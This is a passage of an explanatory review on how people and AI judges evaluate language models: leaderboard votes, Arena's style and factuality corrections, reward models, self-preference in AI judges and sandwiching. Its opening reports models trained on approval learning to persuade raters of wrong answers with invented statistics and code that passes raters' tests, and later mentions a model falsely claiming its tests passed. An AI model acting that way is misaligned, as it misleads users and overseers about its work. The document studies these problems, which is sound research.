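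If we assume correctness didn't change, the approval formula shows where the extra approval came from. Each extra accepted answer raises approval, but it raises the raters' error rate if it is wrong and lowers it if it is right. The contribution of wrong answers to the rise in approval is therefore the average of that rise and the rise in the error rate. For programming this is 14.35 points, so essentially all the additional approval went to wrong programs. For the reading model trained on Arena votes, wrong answers account for 8.4 of the 9.4 points.

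A model can raise its reward by getting more answers right or by making its answers look right. Getting more right is hard for a small model facing difficult questions. Before training, the reading model sometimes began by defending one option and finished by defending the other, which raters spotted easily. After training, its arguments were consistent, and it backed wrong answers with selective quotations or invented statistics that raters found persuasive.

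After training, the programming model wrote code that was harder to follow, so raters had to rely on running tests. Its wrong programs often passed all of the three to five tests a rater wrote. In one example, the rater accepted a program from the trained model that passed all the rater's tests but only 26.8% of the official ones. The earlier model's program for the same problem was easier to read and passed 58.3% of the official tests, but it failed the rater's first test.

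Raters used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after the training, and with the trained programming model they took slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests, so reduced effort doesn't explain the result. Between 71% and 90% of raters, depending on the case, made more errors after the training, so a few gullible people don't explain it either. Wen and colleagues also ran a control in which they rewarded the model for correctness itself. That model became more accurate, and its wrong answers misled people far less often, so the problem came from the reward and not from reinforcement learning as such.

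The experiment made the raters' task hard, though. A 5,000-token passage takes roughly 15 minutes to read at an ordinary pace, and they had three. Someone with time to read it all would catch more of the invented quotations. The programming rule also gave an especially strong incentive to pass easy tests and fail hard ones. But most people would spend less than 15 minutes on a single vote, and few leaderboard visitors earn a bonus for being right.

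It is less clear how far the result applies to current models, which are much larger and more accurate than these two. Training with automatic checks, which resembles the control experiment, should also reduce the problem for mathematics and code, though not for medical advice or business plans. A more accurate model makes fewer mistakes, but those that remain are likely to be the hardest for people to spot.

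### What people think helped them

A rater who misses an error in an answer might still know whether a tool was useful over an afternoon's work. Two research groups have tested this with programmers, whose results they could measure.

Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The RealHumanEval*, gave 243 people, most of them computing students, 35 minutes to solve short coding tasks. Some had no AI help, and others had a model that either completed their code as they typed or answered questions in a chat window. The researchers recorded how long each task took and how often people accepted the model's suggestions or copied code from its answers. Afterwards people rated the model's helpfulness from 1 to 10.

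| Model | Suggestions accepted | Chat answers copied | Helpfulness | Change in time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7b | 9% | 29% | 4.2 | 10 seconds longer |
| CodeLlama-34b | 5% | 27% | 3.3 | 64 seconds shorter |
| GPT-3.5 | 15% | 35% | 5.1 | 78 seconds shorter |

People without AI needed about 400 seconds per task. CodeLlama-34b reduced that time and CodeLlama-7b did not, yet people accepted fewer suggestions from the larger model and rated it less helpful. They complained that its suggestions ignored the code they had already written, and its chat answers took about ten seconds to arrive, twice as long as those of the other two models. When people did accept a suggestion from CodeLlama-34b, they were more likely to keep it than one from CodeLlama-7b.

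This suggests that people's ratings partly reflected how irritating a model was. But the evidence is thin, because only 25 to 35 people used each version of each model. Apart from the GPT-3.5 result, the differences from working without AI could be due to chance, and so could the difference in acceptance between the two CodeLlama models. The firmest comparison is between the chat versions of those two models, where people finished tasks about 23% faster with the larger one (95% confidence interval 3% to 39%). GPT-4o got the highest rating, 6.9, but did not make people significantly faster than GPT-3.5 did. No model led people to complete significantly more tasks.

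Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested more realistic work in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Sixteen developers brought 246 tasks from large open-source projects that they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none, and most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

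Before the tasks, developers predicted that AI would cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut that time by 20%. AI had increased it by 19%. Outside experts also expected a saving, with economists predicting 39% and machine learning researchers 38%.

The slowdown may well be out of date. In a follow-up, METR (2026) collected data on more than 800 tasks by 57 developers using newer tools. The ten who had also taken part in the first trial needed 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For newly recruited developers the saving was 4%, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, but METR thinks the true saving is probably larger. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk doing them without AI.

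So AI probably does speed up developers now, and they may be closer to the truth when they say so, but they still seem to exaggerate. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, the median respondent said AI made them three times as fast, while the median estimates of how much more valuable it made their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. Seven people gave at least two estimates of ten times or more. Two of them had work with publicly visible results, and METR was confident that both had overstated the gain.

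Unlike the first trial, none of this evidence measures the error directly. METR knows of no other study that has compared people's beliefs with experimental results for the same people and the same outcome. The claim that people misjudge how much AI helps them therefore rests mainly on evidence from 16 developers and the AI tools of early 2025.

Data from companies suggest the same thing but do not settle the question. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, cites May 2026 figures on 22,000 developers whose employers use the analytics firm Faros AI. Individual output had risen, but code review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change had all grown several times faster than output. A developer who feels faster may be right about their own work but not see the hours a colleague spends checking it. However, the figures have no comparison group to show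 what would have happened at these companies without AI.

Preferring a tool that doesn't save time isn't necessarily a mistake either. One of METR's developers compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. Someone who finds work less tiring with the tool has a good reason to choose it, even if the work takes longer. Their vote is evidence of what they enjoy using, and their employer would be wrong to treat it as evidence of speed.

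### Where votes are good evidence

Raters go wrong when they lack information that matters: a fact they don't know, the result of a test they didn't run, the other side of a quarrel, or a time they didn't measure. Their votes are much better evidence when everything that matters is in the text they read.

Tone is one example. If a reader finds an answer cold or condescending, no expert can show that it wasn't so to that reader. The same goes for taste. *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (2026) compares how people and models judge coding style. It avoids scoring individual judgements against a correct answer, because subjective questions don't have one.

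People are also good at noticing whether an answer does what they asked. Crowdworkers agreed almost perfectly about refusals and nearly always penalised an answer to the wrong question. In their analysis of Arena votes, Li and colleagues found that novelty, the absence of severe errors and keeping to the limits set in the prompt counted most for creative writing. A reader can judge novelty and whether the answer keeps to those limits by reading it.

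Readers know whether they could follow an answer, so they can judge whether it was clear to them. But they can follow an argument without learning anything true from it, as did the readers who accepted consistent arguments for wrong answers. First impressions can also affect judgements of things in plain view. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers underestimated how much assertive and complex answers repeated themselves.

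The same limits apply when people compare a model's ordinary answer with its elicited one. Their votes can show whether the model could have given a friendlier, shorter or more imaginative answer. But if the ordinary answer is confidently wrong and the elicited one is hesitant but right, people may prefer the wrong one, and elicitation would then appear to have made the model worse. To study tone alone, researchers can show people two versions of an answer that make the same claims.

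## Correcting votes for style and factual error

Arena collects millions of votes on answers that models write on the spot, so it can't rewrite the answers to differ only in tone, as a researcher can with a few hundred. Instead, it corrects the votes afterwards. Since 2024 it has estimated how much length and formatting influence voters and removed that effect from the ratings. Since July 2026 it has also checked the factual claims in a sample of answers and offered a ranking that takes the results into account.

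### Holding style equal

The first correction comes from LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024). LMSYS is the research group in which Chatbot Arena began. Its method, style control, adds terms for style to the Bradley–Terry formula:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\Big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_k \gamma_k z_k\Big)$$

Here $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the strengths of the two models, with one unit worth about 174 rating points. Each $z_k$ measures how much more of a style feature A's answer has than B's, and $\gamma_k$ is the weight voters give that feature. The four features are the answer's length in tokens and its numbers of headings, list items and bold passages. The strengths and weights all come from a single fit to the votes. The style-controlled rating uses only $\beta$, so it predicts how a model would do against an opponent whose answers had the same length and formatting.

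The differences are relative. If the two answers have $f_A$ and $f_B$ of a feature, the formula starts from

$$\frac{f_A - f_B}{f_A + f_B},$$

which is 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens but 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20. It then rescales these values so that their standard deviation across all comparisons is 1.

The method works because a model's answers vary in length. Suppose A and B meet 1,000 times, and their answers always differ in length by one standard deviation. A's answer is longer 800 times and wins 60% of those votes. It is shorter the other 200 times and wins 48%. Overall, A wins 57.6% of the votes, a lead of 53 points. The fit attributes the difference between 60% and 48% to length and predicts that A would win 54% of votes between equally long answers, so A's style-controlled lead is only 28 points.

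LMSYS estimated these weights from Arena's votes:

| Feature | Weight | Rating points per standard deviation | Weight if length is left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 43 | – |
| List items | 0.031 | 5 | 0.111 |
| Headings | 0.024 | 4 | 0.044 |
| Bold passages | 0.019 | 3 | 0.056 |

Length matters most. The formatting weights are larger when the fit leaves out length, presumably because long answers also tend to have more lists and headings.

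Some models moved a long way in the ranking, in which several could then share a place.

| Model | All prompts | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |

The two small models had owed much of their position to presentation. The leader kept its place either way.

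### What the adjustment can get wrong

LMSYS concedes that its analysis is observational. On a reasoning question, for example, an answer that works through the steps is longer and may also be better. If people vote for it because the steps helped them, the fit still attributes some of those votes to length, and the model's adjusted score is too low.

Newer evidence shows how hard it is to separate the two. In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had ten AI agents each train the same base model into a chat assistant, and people compared the results on a site modelled on Arena. The longer answer won 72% of decisive votes overall, 57% when it was less than 1.2 times as long as the other, and 81% when it was more than 6.7 times as long.

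Style control narrowed the spread between the ten models from 365 points to 208. It also removed the 21-point lead that NVIDIA's own assistant, built from the same base model, had over the best of the ten. Models that wrote longer answers still tended to rank higher, though the correlation between answer length and rating fell from 0.78 to 0.72.

The model that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash trained had a median answer length of 61 tokens, and it came last even after style control raised its score by 91 points. This could mean that the correction was too weak or that the short answers really were worse. The agent then trained the model further using the voters' feedback. The median answer grew to 508 tokens, and the model's style-controlled deficit to NVIDIA's assistant shrank from 207 points to 35. A 61-token answer often leaves out something the reader needs, so some of that gain probably reflects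 better answers. But style control uses a single average weight for length, which can't separate useful detail from padding.

The weights also vary between groups of voters and prompts. In the first round of votes that Huang and colleagues collected, list items had a weight of 0.29, bold passages 0.22 and length 0.17. In the second round, a few days later, length had a weight of 0.39 and bold passages had no clear effect. These estimates are rough because the rounds had only about 800 and 1,100 votes, but in both rounds the interval for list items lay entirely above Arena's 2024 value. In August 2025, Arena found that style affected votes differently when models could search the web. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), it went back to the plain formula for its search leaderboard while it studied the difference.

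Someone also has to decide what counts as style, and the choice affects the rankings. In Scale AI's ranking, adjusting for length alone moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth. Scale AI also corrects for loading time because its users favoured slower answers, perhaps taking the wait as a sign of careful thought. Adjusting for loading time alone moved Claude Opus 4.1 with extended thinking from second place to seventh. If the extra thinking improved the answers, that adjustment removed some real quality.

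Arena's *Sentiment Control* corrects votes for tone and the number of emoji, using a language model to sort answers into five tones. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. With the correction, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the rankings, while Claude 3.7 rose. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, in 54% of votes, probably because some users had asked the model to insult them. It is odd to correct for tone in those cases, since the model did what the user wanted.

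The same technique is easier to defend when the effect is clearly not a preference. In May 2026 Arena began counting votes from ordinary one-model chats that it had turned into comparisons partway through. It found that these voters favoured the answer on the left, and that models did better if their developer had also made the model that wrote the earlier replies. Arena corrected for each effect by adding a term to the fit.

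### Length control for an AI judge

AlpacaEval is a preference benchmark in which an AI judge replaces the voters. A model answers 805 fixed instructions, and GPT-4 Turbo estimates how likely each answer is to be better than a baseline answer, also from GPT-4 Turbo. The average is the model's win rate. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, found that simply telling a model to be brief or detailed could change this win rate enormously. They fitted the judge's preferences with

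$$\sigma\Big(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi_m \tanh\!\Big(\frac{\Delta}{s}\Big) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\Big),$$

where $\theta_m$ and $\theta_b$ are the strengths of model and baseline, $\Delta$ is the difference in length between their answers and $s$ is its standard deviation. The function tanh flattens out, so beyond a certain point extra length counts for little. The last term allows for the difficulty of instruction $x$, because a model may do well on some kinds of task and badly on others. The length-controlled win rate is the average prediction with the length term set to zero. Unlike Arena, Dubois and colleagues estimate a separate length effect $\phi_m$ for each model.

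| GPT-4 Turbo's instructions | Ordinary win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 22.9% | 41.9% |
| None | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Give as much detail as possible | 64.3% | 51.6% |

The correction also raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. Arena had not yet introduced style control, so its votes still favored longer answers. The correction probably improved agreement because AlpacaEval's judge favored longer answers even more than people did, or because developers had learned to exploit that bias.

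Developers could try to exploit the correction too. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except where an answer was much better than the baseline's and about as long. The correction then attributed the truncated answers' losses to their length and predicted that GPT-4 would do well at equal length. This raised its win rate from 3.7% without length control to 25.9% with it. A penalty on large length effects reduced the corrected rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the uncorrected rate.

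### Checking the claims directly

Style control assumes that presentation may be hiding errors, but it never looks for them. The factuality ranking, which Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026) dates to 14 July 2026, does. Arena describes the following steps:

1. It picks comparisons at random from those on which people have voted.
2. It splits each answer into single claims and keeps those that are objective, unambiguous and checkable on the web. The age of the US president qualifies, but whether the president is doing a good job does not.
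3. Several AI agents search the web and estimate the probability that each claim is true. Arena adjusts these probabilities using a set of claims that have already been checked carefully.
4. It averages the probabilities for each answer and turns the gap between the two averages into a partial win.
5. It fits one rating per model to the votes and these factual results together.

The partial win in step 4 is

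$$y = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\bar p_A - \bar p_B}{\tau}\right),$$

where $\bar p_A$ and $\bar p_B$ are the average probabilities. If A's claims average 0.95, B's average 0.85 and $\tau$ is 0.05, A gets 0.88 of a win and B gets 0.12. That value of $\tau$ is invented. Arena sets it so that the factual results vary as much as the votes do. Since most votes are outright wins or losses, $\tau$ must be small enough for modest gaps in accuracy to count as nearly full wins.

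If only one answer makes checkable claims, the factual comparison is a tie when those claims are true overall and a loss for that answer when they are false. If neither answer makes any, only the vote counts. A model therefore never loses a factual comparison by making no checkable claims, and Arena relies on voters to mark down empty answers.

For step 5, the computer minimises

$$(1-w)\,L_{\text{votes}} + w\,L_{\text{facts}},$$

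plus a small term that keeps the fit stable. Each $L$ is the usual Bradley–Terry loss. The factuality weight $w$ is 25%. Visitors have to switch this ranking on, and as of July they could not change the weight.

Arena had labelled more than 2 million claims by the launch, from about 130,000 comparisons on its text leaderboard and 40,000 on its search leaderboard. In the text data, 76% of comparisons contained at least one checkable claim, answers averaged five claims, and 87% of claims were true. If errors were independent, about half of all answers with five claims would contain at least one false claim, since $0.87^5 \approx 0.50$. Errors probably cluster in some answers, so the true share is likely lower. Answers with web search averaged nearly ten claims, and 89% of those claims were true. The two leaderboards receive different questions, so this small difference is weak evidence of how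 much searching helps.

Voters' preferences and factual accuracy were only weakly correlated across models, which fits the earlier evidence that raters often miss errors. As the factuality weight increased, OpenAI's GPT models and the Grok models mostly rose or held steady, Claude and Gemini models fell or held steady, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's ERNIE 5.1 fell heavily.

Voters liked newer models more, but those models were not always more accurate. Only OpenAI's models had improved steadily on both measures. Google's most factual models were still the Gemini 2.5 series. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, remained the most factual Opus model until version 4.8. Grok 4.1 was much less factual than Grok 4, though later versions recovered some of the loss. These comparisons cover models available in July 2026, and every developer named here except Baidu has released others since.

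### What a 25% weight does

Arena says that, with this weight, models that aren't factual "will be essentially unable to top the leaderboard". A simple case shows how far this claim is true.

Suppose A wins 58% of votes against B but only 40% of factual comparisons, counting partial wins. With just two models, the combined fit gives A a win rate equal to the weighted average of the two results:

$$(1-w)\times 0.58 + w \times 0.40 = 0.58 - 0.18\,w$$

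| Factuality weight | A's combined win rate | A's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58% | 56 |
| 0.25 | 53.5% | 24 |
| 0.44 | 50% | 0 |
| 1 | 40% | −70 |

At 25%, A loses more than half its lead over B, the more accurate model, but still ranks higher. B overtakes A only if the weight exceeds about 0.44.

More generally, a model that wins a share $v$ of votes stays ahead at the default weight as long as its share of factual comparisons exceeds $2 - 3v$:

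| Share of votes | Factual share needed to stay ahead |
|---|---|
| 51% | 47% |
| 55% | 35% |
| 58% | 26% |
| 60% | 20% |
| 67% | 0% |

A model that wins more than two thirds of votes would stay ahead even if it lost every factual comparison. Leads at the top of the leaderboard are usually far smaller. When two models split the vote 51 to 49, a modest difference in accuracy decides their order. So Arena's claim holds for close races but not for a model with a large lead among voters.

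The factual score is also relative, like any Bradley–Terry rating, so the top model could still often be wrong. The share of true claims, which Arena also reports, is a better measure of absolute accuracy.

A higher weight would cause other problems. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) calls the checking "very pedantic" and compares an informative answer that is 90% true with a short answer that is entirely true. Most people would prefer the first, but the second wins the factual comparison. The method also averages claims, so a wrong founding date counts as much as a wrong dose of medicine.

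### Style as a real preference

People often have good reasons to care about style. Headings help a reader find the relevant part of a long answer, and a beginner may need a longer explanation. In such cases, a rating that controls for style leaves out part of what people prefer.

When Arena announced the factuality ranking, it wrote that rewarding style is not incorrect, since communicating well is essential in a chat. It was more concerned that an attractive answer can hide outright errors, and it argued that checking for errors is better than treating style as a sign of them. That is a good argument for the factuality ranking, but it weakens the case for style control, which lowers a model's score for clear headings even when every claim under them is true. Style control has been the leaderboard's default view since May 2025.

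Which rating to use depends on the question. If a model can write well-organised answers but gives users unbroken text unless they ask for something better, it has a preference gap that a style-controlled rating would partly hide. Someone who wants to know which model gives better medical information has more reason to control for style, though checking the information would be better. Publishing both ratings, as LMSYS did in 2024, lets readers see how much of a model's lead depends on presentation.

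### Errors that neither correction reaches

A factual check covers only the claims in an answer. An answer about a medicine could contain five true statements, leave out a dangerous interaction with another drug, and still get full marks. Bad advice based on true facts would also pass, because a search engine can't determine whether someone should take a loan or leave a job.

Some claims are plainly true or false but can't be checked on the web. Arena gives the example of a model that says it ran all the tests and they passed, when it ran none. Arena classes this as a hallucination outside the scope of its factuality score. Statements about a document the user has pasted into the chat can't be checked on the web either.

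Suppose the café owner had pasted her plan into Arena and received the same two answers. Answer A calls the plan strong, which isn't a checkable claim. Answer B points out that her forecast leaves out wages, which can't be checked on the web. If the answers make no other claims, the comparison is excluded from the factual part and her vote for A counts as before. If B also states the legal minimum wage, the factual result is a tie when the figure is right and a loss for B when it is wrong. B gets no credit for noticing the missing wages in any of these cases. Style control might remove the advantage A gets from its neat list of marketing ideas, but A would keep the votes it wins by praising the plan.

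## Using AI to replace or assist human raters

In Arena's factuality ranking, AI agents check individual claims, and voters choose between answers. Many benchmarks also use AI to make that choice, mostly because people are expensive. For *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, for example, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) paid $77.81 to have two AI models mark 2,000 answers. They estimated that paying three people to mark each answer would have cost $5,000 to $7,500 in total. A model can also assist a person who makes the final choice, which matters most when the work is too long or specialised for that person to judge alone.

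### How an AI judge works

The prompt for an AI judge contains a user's request, two answers labelled only A and B, and an instruction to compare them impartially and reply with A, B or a tie. Some judges reason in writing before giving a verdict, and some first write their own answer and compare A and B with it.

The order of the answers can sway a judge, so researchers usually ask twice and swap the order the second time. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, combined the two verdicts like this:

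| A shown first | B shown first | Final verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | A |
| A | Tie | A |
| A | B | Tie |

In the last row the judge picked whichever answer came first, so its verdicts contain no usable information about which was better.

The usual test of an AI judge is how often it agrees with people. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng et al., 2023) set the standard for this test. It compared GPT-4's verdicts with those of 58 experts on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-question conversations. In comparisons where both sides picked a winner, GPT-4 agreed with people 80% to 85% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81% to 82% of the time. The paper also checked AI judges against thousands of voters on Chatbot Arena, and concluded that a strong model matches human preferences about as well as another human does.

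That conclusion holds for the kind of pairs tested. Many pairs of answers in 2023 had an obvious winner, and agreement is easy on those. *JudgeBench* (2024) used harder pairs, in which one answer was objectively correct and the other wrong. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. A GPT-4o judge that wrote its own answer before choosing was right 57% of the time overall, and between 51% and 75% depending on the subject.

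### Testing reward models

Reward models, which give each answer a score, can also replace raters. The first widely used test of them, RewardBench, gave a model 2,985 prompts with two answers each and counted how often it scored the better answer higher. The test became much less useful as reward models improved. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the top reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce worse results when developers used them for RLHF.

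*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) replaced the original RewardBench with a harder test based on new prompts from people. According to *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), the new test has 1,865 cases covering factuality, mathematics, safety, precise instructions, staying on topic and ties. Outside the ties category, each case has one good answer and three bad ones. Models scored about 20 points lower on average than on the original, and their scores correlated strongly with their usefulness in practice.

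Some of the 20 points come from the format alone. If its errors were independent, a reward model that ranks 90% of pairs correctly would put the good answer above all three bad ones only $0.9^3$, or 73%, of the time. Errors on the same prompt are probably related, so the real effect should be smaller, but a lower score on RewardBench 2 doesn't by itself show that the prompts are harder.

### AutoEval

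Arena began publishing ratings from a reward model on 30 July 2026, under the name AutoEval. A new model normally has to wait days for enough votes, but AutoEval gives it a rating in under an hour. Arena labels this rating provisional and updates it when people have voted.

Arena trained the reward model on millions of votes. To rate a new model, Arena takes real prompts from the site and other models' answers to them, and has the new model answer the same prompts. The reward model scores both answers to each prompt. Arena converts the difference between the scores into a probability and uses it to split the vote, such as 0.7 for one answer and 0.3 for the other. It then adds these votes to the human votes on the other models and fits the ratings as usual.

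The reward model predicts people's votes 8% to 10% more accurately than general models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro used as judges. Arena found that these judges struggle when two strong answers have different merits, as is now common. The reward model has learned what Arena's voters in particular tend to pick.

Arena tested AutoEval's ratings by training a version on data up to the end of April 2026 and using it to rate models released later. The correlation with the ranking from human votes was above 0.98. Across more than 40 models, AutoEval ordered pairs correctly more than 90% of the time when the true gap exceeded 10 points, and every time when it exceeded 15. This is very good, since a 10-point lead means winning only 51.4% of votes. The test is also fair, because the reward model was not trained on votes for those models.

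A judge can rank models this well and still be wrong about many single votes. Suppose people prefer model A to model B 55% of the time, and a judge predicts each vote correctly two times in three, with errors at random. The judge will then pick A in

$$0.55 \times \tfrac{2}{3} + 0.45 \times \tfrac{1}{3} = 51.7\%$$

of comparisons. A's lead shrinks from 35 points to 12, but with enough comparisons A still comes first. If the judge also has a slight weakness for B's style that costs A three percentage points, A falls to 48.7% and the ranking is wrong, however many comparisons there are. Length-controlled AlpacaEval corrects for a bias of this kind.

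### Do judges favour their own answers?

An AI judge's preference for its own text would be a more awkward bias, because developers often use their own models to evaluate or train new ones. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that GPT-4 and Llama 2 could often tell their own text from text by people or other models. When the researchers fine-tuned models to change this ability, the models' preference for their own text rose and fell with it.

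On 30 September 2026, Arena reported that AI judges "prefer their own responses 70% more often than humans do". The wording describes a relative increase, so if people chose a model's answers in 40% of comparisons, the model itself would choose them in 68%. An increase of 70 percentage points would be possible only if people chose those answers at most 30% of the time.

Favouritism may not explain all of this large difference. A strong model may rate its own answer higher because the answer is correct and voters missed that. Separating favouritism from accurate judgement requires a measure of quality other than the judge's verdict, and researchers have tried several.

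Chen and colleagues used mathematics problems, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and short programming tasks, all with known answers. Eleven models compared their own answers with those of seven others. Models that solved the tasks better also judged answers better, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90 depending on the task. They chose their own answers more often too, and were mostly right to do so. When exactly one of the two answers was correct and the largest Qwen or Llama model chose its own, that choice was right more than 95% of the time in mathematics and 81% to 89% of the time on the other tasks.

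These figures overstate how well the models judge. A model that always picked its own answer without reading either one would be right 95% of the time if it had the correct answer in 95 of 100 such pairs. The pairs in which the model's own answer is wrong are a better test of its judgment. When Qwen2.5-72B was wrong and its opponent was right, it still chose its own answer 86% of the time in mathematics and 73% of the time on the knowledge test.

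Even this doesn't prove that the model favours itself. A model that has wrongly worked out that the answer is 54 will probably judge 54 correct whoever wrote it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore compares how often a judge votes for its own wrong answer with how often it votes for another model's wrong answer, and counts only the excess as self-preference. Across 37,448 queries, 51% of the earlier findings of self-preference remained statistically significant. The rest could have been evidence that judges are unreliable on questions they can't solve.

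### Answers of equal quality

Questions with an answer key don't cover advice, explanation or creative writing. For those tasks, Yang and colleagues looked for pairs of equally good answers, one written by the judge, so a fair judge should have no reason to prefer its own.

They had 20 models answer 100 everyday requests, such as how to clean a showerhead. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro marked every answer out of 10, and pairs whose average marks differed by no more than 0.25 counted as equal. Each of the 20 models then compared its own answers with equal ones from other models, in both orders. The measure of bias is

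$$\beta = \rho - \rho_0 .$$

Here $\rho$ is how often the judge picks its own answer in both orders. The baseline $\rho_0$ comes from pairs that two other models wrote. The researchers name one answer in each pair as the target, and $\rho_0$ is how often the judge picks it in both orders.

| Judge | Picks its own answer | Baseline | Bias in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +30.7 |
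| Gemma 3 27B | 56.8% | 41.6% | +15.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 39.5% | 37.1% | +2.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 |

Eight of the 20 models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed no clear bias. A benchmark with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its judge could therefore rank Claude too low. Some very capable models were among the most biased in each direction, so choosing the strongest available judge doesn't solve the problem.

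Subtracting the baseline can't remove a judge's general taste in style, contrary to what Yang and colleagues argue. Either answer in a pair can be the target, so a judge that picks the same answer in both orders will pick the target half the time, whatever its taste. The baseline is therefore half the share of pairs on which the judge is consistent. For Llama 3.2 3B it was 0.7%, so that model was consistent on only about 1% of pairs. If LongCat prefers tidy lists and also writes them, it will often choose its own answers without recognising them or favouring them for being its own.

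An AI judge may overrate its own outputs because it recognises them or because they have the qualities it tends to score highly. The difference may not matter much to someone reading a leaderboard, since the score is inflated either way. It does matter for correcting the bias, because hiding every clue to authorship would remove only the first cause.

The equal marks also came from two AI models, which may be biased toward certain kinds of answers. Three experts grouped 1,000 of the answers by quality, and their groupings matched the automatic classification of pairs as equal or unequal in 79.8% of cases. That is respectable, since the researchers had deliberately chosen close cases, but the experts still disagreed with the classification of about a fifth of the pairs.

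*Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) used expert human ratings as the measure of quality instead. It found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave inflated scores to their own answers and to those of related models from the same developer. Excluding a model from judging its own answers is therefore not always enough to prevent this bias.

Newer studies have found weaker self-preference. Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, tested four models on revising texts that had to meet checkable instructions, and found little or no self-preference. Garg (2026), in *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, had models with different trained characters mark the same stories. A judge's character changed its marks, but judges favoured stories from their own character or model family only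 slightly. Self-preference seems to depend on the judge and the task, and a checkable standard probably reduces it.

Chen and colleagues found that judges chose their own wrong answers less often when prompted to reason in writing before giving a verdict, and less often still if they were models trained to reason at length. Yang and colleagues prompted judges to compare answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then took the majority result as the verdict. This reduced bias by 31.5% on average among the models with large biases.

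Another option is to pool the judgements of many models. In *Decentralized Arena* (2026), models judge each other, and the pooled rankings correlated with human judgements by up to 97% across 66 models. Pooling helps if judges make different mistakes. However, *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) found that judges favour models whose errors resemble their own, and that models' errors are becoming more alike as capability rises.

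Measuring the preference gap avoids part of this problem. The researcher compares a model's ordinary answer with its elicited one, so a judge's favouritism towards that model can't decide the result. The judge could still prefer the ordinary answer because it looks more familiar.

### What a judge should agree with

Developers usually validate an AI judge by comparing its choices with human votes, but raters often miss errors that matter. Suppose that in 100 pairs with one correct answer each, voters pick the correct answer in 70.

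| Judge | Correct choices | Agreement with voters |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the voters exactly | 70 | 100% |
| Is always correct | 100 | 70% |
| Is correct 90% of the time, with errors unrelated to the voters' | 90 | 66% |

Selecting judges by their agreement with votes would mean choosing the first and rejecting the third, even though the third makes one-third as many mistakes. The same problem applies to AutoEval, whose accuracy shows that it can predict Arena's votes, including votes for answers that are attractive but wrong. Arena offers it only as a preview of the leaderboard, and it is fine for that purpose, but the 0.98 correlation is not evidence that the highest-rated answers are good for the people who asked.

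A judge that disagrees with the human votes might be better or worse than the voters, and finding out which requires another standard. RewardBench 2 and JudgeBench supply part of that standard with known answers, and Arena's factuality ranking does so with search agents. But an automatic check can often replace the judge on questions with known answers, and it is hard to know whether a judge that did well on those questions can be trusted on others. Chen and colleagues argue that it can to some extent, because ability at a task predicts ability to judge it. They recommend testing a model's own performance in a field before using it as a judge there, and having people review the cases it is likely to get wrong.

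Researchers could also validate AI judges against votes from people who have had time and help to check the answers, like the café owner's second vote, which she cast after seeing her accountant. A judge that picks the critical answer agrees with that vote but not with her first. Such votes cost far more than ordinary ones, but validation needs only hundreds or thousands of them, and the judge can make the remaining comparisons. This approach requires people who can tell which answer is better once they have help.

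### Helping people judge work they could not judge alone

Sandwiching, which scores non-experts working with a model against experts, can test whether such help is enough. Write $U$ for the non-experts' accuracy without help, $A$ for their accuracy with it, and $E$ for the experts' accuracy. The help closes a share

$$\frac{A - U}{E - U}$$

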